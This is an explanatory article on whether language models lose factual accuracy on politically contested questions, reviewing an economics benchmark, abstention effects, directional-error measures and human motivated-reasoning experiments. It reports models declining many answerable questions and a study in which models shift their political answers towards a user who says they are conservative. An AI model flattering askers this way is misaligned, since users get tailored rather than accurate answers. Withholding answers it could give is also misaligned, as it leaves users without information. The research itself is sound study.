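# Do language models lose factual accuracy on politically charged questions?

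## What is being measured

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from very large amounts of text to write replies to whatever users type. People now ask them about politics, and many of those questions have factual answers, such as how a tax affected investment or whether a vaccine causes a disease. Many studies examine which political opinions the models express, while a smaller and newer body of research examines whether they get facts wrong more often on politically divisive subjects.

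Suppose a state raised its minimum wage from $10 to $12 an hour. Whether employers there hired fewer people as a result is an empirical question, and good enough data could in principle settle it. Whether the state should have raised the wage is a normative question, which employment figures alone can't settle because people disagree about whether higher pay is worth some lost jobs.

The economist Milton Friedman used the same example in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1966). He argued that every policy view rests on a prediction about consequences, and that two people can agree on the consequences of a law and still disagree about the law. He guessed that most disagreement over minimum wages came from differing predictions, and that better economics would therefore reduce it. Some seventy years later, McKenzie (2025), in *Was Friedman Wrong about the Minimum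 Wage?*, asked why research had still not settled the debate. Friedman also warned that laymen and experts alike are tempted to bend factual conclusions towards the values they already hold. Studies of language models test for a similar tendency.

Everyday political questions mix factual and normative issues. "Do minimum wages hurt the poor?" sounds factual, but answering it requires deciding whether a household with better hourly pay and fewer hours counts as hurt. A Swiss voter questionnaire includes the normative question of whether the country should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, but hardly anyone answers it without guessing about the effect on jobs. Before grading a model's reply to questions like these, a researcher has to isolate the part that can be right or wrong.

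An empirical question is contested when political or cultural camps expect different answers to it, even if specialists settled it long ago. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, looked for contested questions among 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each with a cause, an outcome and a direction of effect. Four language models, which did not see the published result, stated which direction a pro-government thinker and a pro-market thinker would each expect. A finding counted as contested if the models' majority answers for the two thinkers differed, which happened for 1,056 findings, or about one in ten. Letting models decide which questions are contested and then testing models from the same families on them is slightly odd, but two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications and accepted well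 over 90%.

### Four outcomes and one gap

A model can answer a contested question correctly, answer it wrongly, refuse, or hedge so much that it gives no answer. If a user asks whether a state's minimum wage increase to $12 reduced hiring, and the model replies only that economists disagree and many factors matter, the user learns nothing about that state. But if the evidence is mixed, "mixed" is the correct answer, and Lee and colleagues include it among their possible answers.

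General tests of factual knowledge already distinguish missing information from wrong information. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) grades answers as correct, partially correct, incorrect or unattempted. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) scores long answers against a checklist. It gives zero for a missing fact and a penalty for a contradicted one, on the grounds that a cautious answer should rank above a confidently false one.

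The accuracy gap is accuracy on neutral or uncontested questions minus accuracy on charged or contested ones. A charged question names a politically sensitive subject or uses loaded words. In Lee and colleagues' test, commercial models that outsiders can't download averaged 74.5% on uncontested findings and 60.8% on contested ones, a gap of 13.7 percentage points. The models had to pick one of four labels, which left little room to avoid answering. In ordinary conversation a model can decline to answer, so the size of the gap depends on whether accuracy is calculated over all questions or only the answered ones.

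Here is an invented example, with 100 questions of each kind.

| | Neutral | Charged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered | 90 | 60 |
| Right | 81 | 54 |
| Wrong | 9 | 6 |
| No answer | 10 | 40 |
| Right, as a share of answered | 90% | 90% |
| Right, as a share of all asked | 81% | 54% |

The accuracy gap is zero among answered questions but 27 points among all questions. Users experience the 27-point gap, since they get 81 correct answers per 100 questions in one case and 54 in the other.

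Someone could defend the refusals by pointing out that wrong answers also fell, from 9 to 6. But the user gave up 27 right answers to avoid 3 wrong ones. That is a good trade only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and at that price the model would do better to stay silent on everything. A milder penalty gives a more useful score. The formula in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, if one treats each question as a single check and ignores partial credit, is

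$$s = \frac{\text{right} - 2 \times \text{wrong}}{\text{right} + \text{missing} + 2 \times \text{wrong}}$$

The formula gives a score of 0.58 for the neutral questions and 0.40 for the charged ones. The gap remains even though the formula penalizes a wrong answer more than no answer.

The model answered 60 of the 100 charged questions and got 90% of those right. If it had answered the other 40 too, its score could have been anywhere from 54%, with all 40 wrong, to 94%, with all 40 right. When a model skips questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the questions it answers overstates its accuracy on the full set.

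A model's accuracy can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated over all questions or only those the model attempts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models without web access on 2,104 short factual questions about many subjects. GPT-4.1 got 53.6% of its attempts right and 51.5% of all questions. GPT-5 mini got 49.6% of its attempts right but only 16.0% of all questions, because it did not attempt 67.6% of them. This example compares two models on one set of questions, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing one model's results on neutral and charged sets. Instructions also matter. *AA-Omniscience*, for example, explicitly tells models to abstain when unsure. A comparison of neutral and charged questions therefore has to use the same instructions for both.

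A model can also give correct answers with too much or too little confidence. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, needs to be measured separately from accuracy.

### Rival explanations of a gap

A gap in accuracy that remains after refusals are counted could have several causes, only some of which are political bias in any ordinary sense. Charged questions may be harder. The training text about them may be thin, or plentiful but contradictory. The model's prior, its belief about the claim before it sees the evidence in the task, may happen to be wrong in this case. The developer may have trained the model away from certain conclusions. Or the model may be right and the answer key wrong.

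Models may do worse on contested findings because those findings are harder, and this explanation is difficult to exclude. Lee and colleagues controlled for difficulty when they compared how well models do on results that suit the pro-government camp and results that suit the pro-market camp. Matching findings on rated difficulty reduced that difference only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. They did not match contested findings with uncontested ones, so difficulty could still explain some or all of the 13.7-point gap between those two groups.

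Their averages give some reason to take the objection seriously. In 178 of the 1,056 contested findings, the published result matched neither camp's expectation, presumably often because the study found no clear effect or a mixed one. The averages imply that the commercial models got about 21% of those right, against about 69% of the other contested findings. Excluding the 178 would shrink the gap between contested and uncontested findings to between 5 and 6 points. That isn't a fair comparison either, since the uncontested set must also contain some null and mixed results. Still, a good part of the gap may come from the kind of result a study reported.

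The training-text explanation has suggestive support. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about news articles using only the article, and counted sentences that the article did not support. These were concentrated in topics such as presidential elections, immigration and gun control. The researchers suggest that abundant but conflicting text leaves models with uncertain associations, though they infer this from the pattern of topics and did not examine the training text. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) tests whether models give the same facts to different demographic groups, and reports less stable answers on immigration crime, border security and housing costs. For housing costs, it points to rapid change and many sources, which looks more like a problem of messy information than of political sensitivity.

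One way to separate the effects of political charge and weak knowledge is to measure what a model knows before adding the charge. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) does this with questions about German parties. A GPT model tended to reject false claims about the far-right AfD firmly even where its knowledge was weak, and its rejections did not rise steadily with knowledge, so weak knowledge can't account for the pattern.

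Testing the influence of priors requires a different design, in which the evidence stays fixed and only the label changes, as in psychology experiments that show people the same numbers under different headings. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave models 20,000 synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The numbers were identical whether the records described the exposure as Covid-19 vaccination, alcohol use, or "X". Yang built the effect into the data, so the correct answer is not in dispute. *Polistemics* (2026) similarly replaces party names in election information with labels such as "Party A" while keeping the evidence the same.

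If the conclusion changes with the label, the label caused the change, but that alone doesn't show why. Yang says that showing the change follows the model's prior requires measuring that prior separately, before the model sees any data. Showing motivated reasoning, meaning a selective search for or weighing of evidence in favour of a preferred conclusion, also requires a record of the model's working, because a sensible analyst with a strong prior and a biased one can reach the same answer. Yang also notes that using a prior is not always a defect. It is reasonable to believe that alcohol is more likely than a vaccine to cause throat cancer, but that belief will mislead a model whose dataset happens to show otherwise. Such an error shows that the model departed from the data it was given, but not whether it is misinformed about the world.

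To measure the effect of training, researchers can compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version its developer later tuned to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues report results for both versions of two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In each base model, accuracy was already 9.4 points lower on contested findings than on uncontested ones. After tuning, the gap was 17.1 points in the larger model and 14.1 in the smaller, because accuracy rose on both kinds of question but less on the contested ones. Tuning may have discouraged some conclusions, or it may help most on easy questions, but results from two small models from one company aren't enough to tell which.

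Measuring accuracy also requires an answer key, which is hard to write for questions such as whether minimum wages reduce employment. Theory doesn't settle the question. IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages* explains that a minimum wage can sometimes raise employment where employers have power over wages. Summaries of the evidence also disagree. In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2021) collected the published US studies since 1992 and, where they could, had each study's researchers choose the estimate that best represented it. Of these estimates, 79.2% were negative, meaning that employment fell as the minimum wage rose, and 46.2% were negative and statistically significant at the 5% level. Neumark and Shirley interpret these results as strong evidence of job losses among less-skilled workers.

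Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, reviewed an overlapping literature that also included European and Canadian studies, and called the job effects small. They divided the percentage change in a group's employment by the percentage change in its average wage. The median across 72 published studies was −0.13, so a policy that raises a group's average wage by 10% would reduce the group's employment by about 1.3%.

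Both summaries can be true, since most estimates can be both negative and small. But a model that answers "little or no effect" will pass with one grader and fail with the other. The dispute continues. PolicyEd's *Minimum Wage* (2026) presents Neumark's view that most credible evidence shows lower employment among low-skill workers. Dube, in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, compares states that raised their minimum wage with states that stayed at the federal level. Restaurant pay grew by about 7.7% more in the states that raised it, while relative restaurant employment changed by 0.3%, give or take 3.3 percentage points. That range includes both zero and the loss of about 1% that the −0.13 median would predict.

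Lee and colleagues avoid some of this by asking what a particular study found in its own setting. They acknowledge that their answer key still depends on which questions economists study and which results journals publish.

### Opinion lean and factual error

Much of the public argument about political bias in chatbots draws on opinion tests, which ask a model to agree or disagree with political statements and place it on a left–right scale. Most of the statements are value judgments that can't be scored as right or wrong. Political opinions also don't determine factual accuracy, since a person who wants a higher minimum wage can report the job losses accurately and an opponent can exaggerate them.

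A factually accurate model can appear to favor one political side. Of the contested findings in Lee and colleagues' set that matched one camp's expectation, 57.7% matched the pro-government camp, so a model that got all of them right would side with that camp more often than not. Conversely, a model could be wrong half the time and still look balanced if its errors fell equally on both sides.

A model's opinion score in one setting also poorly predicts its opinions in another. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the Swiss questionnaire mentioned above and found that they agreed most with the left, as expected. When eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, they agreed most with parties of the centre, and a model's questionnaire position did not predict its votes, though a sample of eight is too small to detect anything but a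 strong link. Votes on laws are still value judgements, and if the questionnaire predicts those poorly, there is little reason to trust it to predict factual accuracy.

The scores also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 survey questions to six models. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker claimed in one sentence to be a conservative Republican, this fell to 14–43%.

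A directional error is a wrong answer that leans towards what one political camp expects, and counting such errors measures something different from the error rate. In Wang and colleagues' news test, 21.3% of the sentences written by DeepSeek's 7B chat model were unsupported by the article, compared with 7.8% for GPT-4o-Mini. Yet a classifier labelled almost the same share of those unsupported sentences left-leaning, 69.8% for DeepSeek's model and 66.9% for GPT-4o-Mini. This measure of political lean is less reliable than the error rate, because the classifier was trained on whole articles and had to label every sentence left or right, even invented ones with no political content. A share above 50% is therefore meaningful only if the classifier splits such sentences evenly.

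## Accuracy on ideologically contested and uncontested questions

Lee and colleagues asked 20 models to predict the findings of published economics papers. Each question briefly describes a study's setting, a cause and an outcome. The model chooses one of four answers: the cause increases the outcome, decreases it, has no statistically significant effect, or has a mixed effect that differs between groups or methods. In one question, the setting is American data on stimulus cheques and government spending up to 2008, the cause is a rise in government spending, and the outcome is total output. GPT-5.2 chose "increase", reasoning that deficit spending raises demand. Another question is about the effect of China's land reform of 1978–84 on child mortality by sex. The right answer is "mixed", because the effect depended on the child's sex and the makeup of the family.

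The questions come from an earlier project, *EconCausal* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), which collected findings from 2,595 papers that first appeared as working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, and later in one of eight leading journals. GPT-5 mini extracted the findings in three separate passes, and the researchers kept only those that appeared in at least two. Three other models then scored each finding, and the researchers dropped the 27.3% that scored too low. Three economics professors, two of them members of the research team, reviewed a sample of 206 findings and approved 86.6% of those that had passed the filter. They more often objected that a finding was not central to its paper than that the direction of its effect was recorded wrongly.

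The four labelling models judged what a pro-government and a pro-market thinker would each expect. The researchers first told them that most findings are not contested, and that a political subject alone does not make a finding contested. The disagreement had to follow directly from the divide between state intervention and free markets. The effect of corporate tax on business investment qualifies, but the effect of an oil price shock on inflation doesn't, because both camps expect the same thing. The labelling models couldn't see the recorded result, but they did see the paper's title, which sometimes includes the result.

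All 20 models did worse on the contested findings. The gap ranged from 7.2 points for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 18.5 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap was nearly as large among open models, which anyone can download, as among closed ones.

| Accuracy (%) | Uncontested | Contested, all 1,056 | Contested, result fits a camp (878, estimate) | Contested, result fits neither camp (178, estimate) |
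| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed models, mean of 13 | 74.5 | 60.8 | 69 | 21 |
| Open models, mean of 7 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 60 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.5 | 76.3 | 83 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7 | 66.2 | 70 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8 | 62.9 | 70 | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.2 | 49.3 | 58 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.4 | 48.1 | 56 | 9 |

### Findings that fit neither camp

The last two columns are not Lee and colleagues' own figures. They are estimates worked out from the accuracies in their appendix. The closed models averaged 72.5% on the 507 findings that fit the pro-government camp's expectation and 64.1% on the 371 that fit the pro-market camp's. Together that makes about 605 right answers out of 878, or 69%. Their 60.8% on all 1,056 contested findings amounts to about 642 right answers, which leaves about 37 for the remaining 178:

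$$\frac{0.608 \times 1056 - 0.725 \times 507 - 0.641 \times 371}{178} \approx 0.21$$

An accuracy of 21% is slightly worse than random guessing among four answers. Politics isn't needed to explain it, because models tend to predict either an increase or a decrease, and they do about as badly on null and mixed results in general. In *EconCausal*, which covers both contested and uncontested findings, 19 models correctly identified an average of about 80% of increases and 65% of decreases. They correctly identified only 10–18% of null results and 14–25% of mixed ones, depending on whether the paper was in economics or finance.

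Removing the 178 findings from the contested set alone would cut the gap to between 5 and 6 points, but this overstates how much they matter, because the uncontested set also contains null and mixed results. The accuracies in *EconCausal* imply that such results make up roughly 11% of the benchmark. In the contested set, the findings that fit neither camp make up 17%. If that share were also 11%, the closed models' accuracy on the contested set would rise from 60.8% to about 64%. The contested set's larger share of these results therefore explains about 3 of the 13.7 points for closed models and about 3 of the 12.1 points for open models.

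This estimate is rough because some of the 878 findings that fit a camp's expectations are probably null results too. A supporter of minimum wages, for example, might expect no change in employment. Each additional 5 percentage points of null or mixed results in the contested set would explain about 2.5 more points of the gap.

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in Lee and colleagues' test, has a gap of 8.3 points between uncontested and contested findings, which may come only from the mix of correct answers in each group. Its scores in *EconCausal* are almost exactly what a program would get by answering "increase" every time. If it did the same in Lee and colleagues' test, its accuracy in each group is the share of findings that report an increase, and the gap is the difference between those shares. In a table, this gap looks the same as those of models that read the question.

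### Harder by selection

About 10 of the 13.7 points remain unexplained, and the way the labelling models chose the contested findings could account for much of this. Two camps usually agree about an effect when theory clearly predicts its direction, as with oil prices and inflation. They disagree when there are decent arguments for two different answers, and even an economist with no political views would find those questions harder. Because models did the labelling, an effect that was obvious to the four labelling models was probably obvious to many of the 20 tested models too.

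Three economists each answered ten of the basic *EconCausal* questions and got only 15 of the 30 right. Closed models scored about 20 points higher on the same questions in both economics and finance. Thirty answers are too few for a serious comparison between economists and models, but they suggest that the description of a study's setting often isn't enough to work out what the study found. A wrong answer may therefore mean only that the model failed to guess one study's result, not that it holds a false belief about the economy.

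Published results also conflict. *EconCausal* includes 415 pairs of comparable findings from papers linked by citation, and in 124 of them the two papers reported different kinds of effect. Suppose nine good studies find that a policy reduces employment and a tenth, in an unusual setting, finds that it doesn't. If the tenth study is in the benchmark, a model that knows the literature well will probably get the question wrong. Studies seem likely to conflict more often on contested subjects, though nobody has checked this here. If they do, even an ideal reader of the literature would be less accurate on those subjects.

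Some models may also have been trained on the papers. Given only the questions, Gemini 3 Flash correctly named the title, an author and the journal for 59% of 68 findings, compared with 7% for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash also has the smallest gap, but across models, naming the paper had no consistent relationship with getting its result right. Memorization could still have affected the answers, because a model could have memorized a result without memorizing its source.

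A better comparison group would be findings with two plausible answers, neither tied to a political side, such as how a change in a firm's internal organisation affects its output. If models did as badly on those as on contested questions, ambiguity would explain the gap. Lee and colleagues' uncontested set mixes such findings with easy ones.

### Which camp's results the models predict

Comparing the two kinds of contested finding with each other avoids much of this problem, since both kinds have two plausible answers. Lee and colleagues subtract accuracy on results that fit the pro-market expectation from accuracy on results that fit the pro-government one:

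$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{gov}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{market}}$$

A model that answers 70% of the first group and 60% of the second correctly has a difference of +10 points. The difference was positive for 17 of the 20 models. Some differences in the table below are off by 0.1 points because the accuracies are rounded. The last column is the directional error score, which measures which way the wrong answers lean.

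| | Fits pro-government camp (%) | Fits pro-market camp (%) | Difference (points) | Directional error score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed models, mean | 72.5 | 64.1 | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Open models, mean | 66.1 | 51.9 | +14.2 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5 | 55.3 | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6 | 55.8 | +12.8 | +6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 41.8 | +9.3 | −3.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1 | 75.5 | +1.6 | −3.9 |
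| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 | −10.2 |

The three exceptions, Gemini 3 Flash and two of the three Claude models, are better described as even than as leaning towards the market. With 507 findings in one group and 371 in the other, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 3 points, so even Opus 4.6's −3.3 is weak evidence of a lean. The Claude models don't share a single pattern, since the third, Haiku 4.5, has a difference of +12.8.

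The mix of answers also affects this difference. Llama 3.2 1B, which appears to answer "increase" to everything, has a difference of +9.3 points because increases are more common among results that fit the pro-government camp. But the mix explains little of the difference for the 20 models together. Lee and colleagues ran a logistic regression on all 17,560 answers to estimate how the odds of a right answer depend on several factors at once. After they controlled for the model, the subject, the rated difficulty and the kind of effect, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.5 times as high when the result fit the pro-government camp. Adding the kind of effect to the controls reduced the estimate by only about a tenth.

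This lean may be partly sensible. Of the findings that fit one camp, 57.7% fit the pro-government one, so a forecaster who knew nothing about a particular study would do best to bet on the pro-government answer, and would then look biased by this measure. Better-informed models should rely less on this bet, and the results roughly fit that. Of the five models with the highest accuracy on contested findings, four have differences smaller than 4 points in either direction. The fifth, Grok 3-mini, has a difference of +16.6 points, so knowledge can't fully explain the lean. And if choices about what to study and publish skew the set of findings, the 57.7% is a poor guide to how policies work.

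### The directional error score

The directional error score counts wrong answers instead of right ones. It takes the wrong answers that match the pro-government expectation, subtracts those that match the pro-market expectation, and expresses the result as a share of all wrong answers:

$$B_{\text{dir}} = \frac{E_{\text{gov}} - E_{\text{market}}}{E_{\text{all}}}$$

The score is easy to misread because models have more opportunities to err towards the market than towards the government. A model can make a pro-market error only on a finding where the pro-market answer is wrong, which includes all 507 findings that fit the pro-government view. It can make a pro-government error on only 371 findings.

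A hypothetical model that treated both camps identically would still get a negative score. If it got 30% of each group wrong, and every wrong answer was the one the other camp expects, it would make 152 pro-market errors on the 507 pro-government findings and 111 pro-government errors on the 371 pro-market findings. Its score would be (111 − 152) / 263, or −15.6%. If some of the wrong answers were "no effect" or "mixed" and matched neither camp, the score would be closer to zero but still negative.

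This imbalance explains why the errors of Llama 3.1 8B appear to lean towards the market even though the model is 9.3 points more accurate on pro-government findings. It got about 248 of the 507 pro-government findings wrong and about 216 of the 371 pro-market ones, so it made more errors on the pro-government findings despite a lower error rate. The negative scores of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are likewise weak evidence of a pro-market lean. The positive scores of 15 of the 20 models are stronger evidence of a pro-government lean than they appear to be, because the imbalance pushes scores down.

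### Matching for difficulty

Findings that fit the pro-market camp might just be harder to predict. To check, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of each of the 878 findings from 1 to 5, based on factors such as how much expertise the question requires and how plausible the opposite result would be. They then paired each pro-market finding with one from the other group that had the same rating and subject, where a match existed, which left 352 findings on each side. Accuracy was 59.5% on the matched pro-market findings and 69.0% on the others, so the difference fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

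Matching also made the groups equal in size, so an even-handed model would score about zero on directional error. The number of models with a positive score rose from 15 to 18. Dropping unusual findings could explain part of that increase, but the arithmetic does predict an increase.

The difficulty ratings are questionable. GPT-5-mini was given the recorded result when it rated each finding, and it is also one of the tested models, with a difference of +9.7 points. If a pro-market result differed from the model's own prediction, the model may have rated the question as difficult for that reason. Matching on its ratings would then remove some of the lean that the researchers wanted to measure, and the true difference would be larger than 9.5 points. If the ratings are mostly noise, however, the matched groups could still differ a lot in real difficulty. Ratings from economists who hadn't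 seen the results would give a cleaner test.

The lean doesn't seem to come from the wording of the question. Lee and colleagues tested 16 of the models with the original prompt and five variants, and the average difference stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 12.9 and 14.6 for open ones. Showing a model one solved example first didn't reliably help. When the pro-market answer was correct, a pro-market example made models 4.6 points less likely to choose it.

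The lean varies by subject. It was larger in healthcare than in trade, where the difference was only 1.0 point. But only 38 contested findings concern trade, compared with 101 on health and 218 on labour, so a few more papers could change the trade figure a great deal. Older models are more accurate on pro-government results, while the most recent ones tested are closer to even or slightly better on pro-market results. Averages over this panel may therefore be a poor guide to newer models.

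### Health, history and other subjects

Outside this data set, direct comparisons are scarce. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a system built on language models to predict the outcomes of 276 experiments from the economics literature. It was right 78% of the time, but did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Those subjects are politically sensitive, but they also involve complicated human behaviour, so here too the system may have done worse because the outcomes were harder to predict.

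*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) sorted 12 health claims by how well the evidence supports them. Some were plainly false, some exaggerated a real effect, and some were reasonable but worded too absolutely. Four models rated their agreement with each claim on a seven-point scale. Qi and Lerman then presented a counterclaim, varying its source from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization and its evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. They divided the shift in the model's rating by the combined strength of source and evidence, so a score of zero means the rating didn't change.

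On plainly false claims, including some about genetically modified food and 5G, the models' average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.26, and no model reversed its position. On the reasonable but absolute claims, Llama 3.3 70B averaged about 0.73. How settled the answer was apparently mattered most, since the models gave stable replies on heated subjects that had a clear answer. This fits the suspicion that contested economic questions are hard because they are unsettled. However, the experiment measures how easily a counterclaim moves a model, not how often the model is right, and it covers only 12 claims.

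*ConsistencyAI* found no robust relationship between how controversial a subject is and how consistently models state the facts about it to different people. The most consistent subject was the US trade deficit, and the least consistent was housing costs, which is less openly partisan than most of the others. Abortion access was the third least consistent. The results for crime by illegal immigrants are confusing, because the paper ranks this subject second most consistent in its topic analysis but also lists immigration crime among the subjects with less stable answers. Consistency is only indirect evidence of accuracy, since a model can repeat the same wrong figure to everyone.

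*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on 500 historical events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, a government or movement promotes a distorted account. The models were asked about each event in 11 formats, such as a plain question, a museum label and a newspaper article. Three other models judged whether each reply was closer to the accepted account than to the distorted one. With neutral prompts, the share of replies that most judges did not consider closer to the accepted account ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral 7B. These shares depend heavily on the judge. For Qwen3-32B, the share was 11% with one judge and 26% with another.

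All 500 events are contested, so these error rates have no baseline. Mistral 7B might do just as badly on the dates of uncontroversial treaties. One reply in the paper suggests that ignorance plays a part. The prompt was for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident of 1957. It didn't name the event, which was the Kyshtym disaster, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals and Soviet officials covered it up. The model wrote about a dam that burst and killed hundreds of people. That is badly wrong, but it also differs from the Soviet version, which denied that anything serious had happened.

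## Human experiments on political reasoning, repeated with models

Researchers can rule out differences in difficulty by keeping the task the same and changing only its subject. Psychologists ran such experiments on people years before anyone ran them on language models, and some of the model studies reuse the original materials.

### The skin cream and the gun law

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results from a made-up study. In one version, the study tested a new cream for skin rashes. Some patients used it for two weeks and others didn't, and the table gave the number in each group who got better or worse. In another version, the study compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't, and the table gave the number in each group where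 crime rose or fell the next year.

Both versions used the same numbers. Kahan and colleagues also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer. Each participant saw one of the four resulting versions and then chose between two statements, for example that people who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who didn't, or that they were more likely to get worse.

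The example below uses numbers from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, which presents them in the gun version of the task. This example uses the skin cream labels instead and adds two columns of figures that participants would have to work out themselves.

| | Got better | Got worse | Total | Share who got better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
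| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Most people use one of two shortcuts. Some compare 223 with 75, see that about three times as many cream users got better as got worse, and conclude that the cream works. But this ignores the patients without the cream, about five times as many of whom got better as got worse. Other people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that more patients recovered with the cream. But the cream group is more than twice as large, so it has more recoveries and also more failures. The correct method compares the shares:

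$$\frac{223}{223+75} \approx 0.748 \quad < \quad \frac{107}{107+21} \approx 0.836$$

If the 298 cream users had recovered at the same rate as the other patients, about 249 of them would have got better, but only 223 did. The results suggest, then, that the cream makes rashes worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

Now suppose the columns are headed "crime increased" and "crime decreased", and the rows are cities with and without a handgun ban. By the same arithmetic, crime was less likely to rise in cities with a ban, which is what American liberals tend to expect. Swapping the headings gives the result conservatives tend to expect.

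A difference of 8.8 points in samples of this size is barely statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but participants only had to say which conclusion the results supported.

### Numerate partisans

Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to use numbers in reasoning. Among those who got at least seven questions right, roughly the top tenth, 75% read the neutral skin cream table correctly, but only 57% read the politically charged gun table correctly, even though both used the same data.

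The best-known result is that the gap in accuracy between answers that suited partisans' own side and answers that suited the other side was larger among more numerate people. Kahan and colleagues used a regression to estimate partisans' accuracy at low numeracy (three right answers on the test) and high numeracy (seven). With low numeracy, partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly if the right answer suited their side than if it suited the other side. With high numeracy, the difference was 45 points. On the skin cream table, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well.

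Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people did the harder calculation mainly when they disliked the answer the shortcut gave. Reasoning this way can make sense for the individual, because one citizen's belief about handguns has almost no effect on crime, while a belief that offends friends and coworkers can damage those relationships.

The estimates are imprecise, however. The 20-point increase, from 25 to 45, has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could be as small as 4. Higher numeracy raised liberals' accuracy by 32 points when the answer suited them and by 11 when it didn't, but each figure has a margin of error of 20.

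Later studies mostly failed to find that numeracy makes partisanship worse. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. Kahan had argued that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. The new study kept the original numbers and covered five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes.

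People were still 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them about equally whether it suited them or not. On gun control, politics even made less difference among the more numerate half (2 points) than among the less numerate half (about 19 points), although this difference between the halves could be due to chance.

In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres studied people's existing beliefs rather than how they read new data. They asked two American samples about 17 scientific claims that other people had rated as politically divisive. If people use their reasoning skills to defend their side, better reasoners should be more likely to believe a claim in one party and less likely to believe it in the other. This pattern appeared for none of the claims in one sample and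 for three in the other: global warming, evolution and the big bang. Across 68 comparisons (17 claims, two parties and two samples), better reasoning went with the scientific position in 40 and against it in 6.

Pennycook and colleagues argue that earlier research generalized from unusual cases, because it relied most on subjects such as global warming, evolution and the big bang. Correlations between beliefs and reasoning skill can't show how someone would read a particular table, but they do make it look unlikely that clever people are generally more biased.

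The human studies therefore support a moderate partisan effect on how people read data, but give little reason to expect the effect to be larger in more able people. So a more capable language model need not be more partisan.

### Prior beliefs and motives

Even the moderate effect may not come from a wish to support one's own side. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, point out that switching a study's result changes how plausible it seems as well as how welcome it is. Even a reader with no political motive may check an implausible result more carefully.

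In Kahan (2016), *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, the distinction rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one person starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a gun ban reduces crime, and another starts with odds of 1 to 4. If both give the table a likelihood ratio of 2, their odds double to 8 to 1 and 1 to 2. They still disagree, but both have read the table correctly. In confirmation bias, a person's prior distorts the likelihood ratio. In politically motivated reasoning, the wish to agree with one's group shapes both the prior and the likelihood ratio, so the two biases can look alike to an observer.

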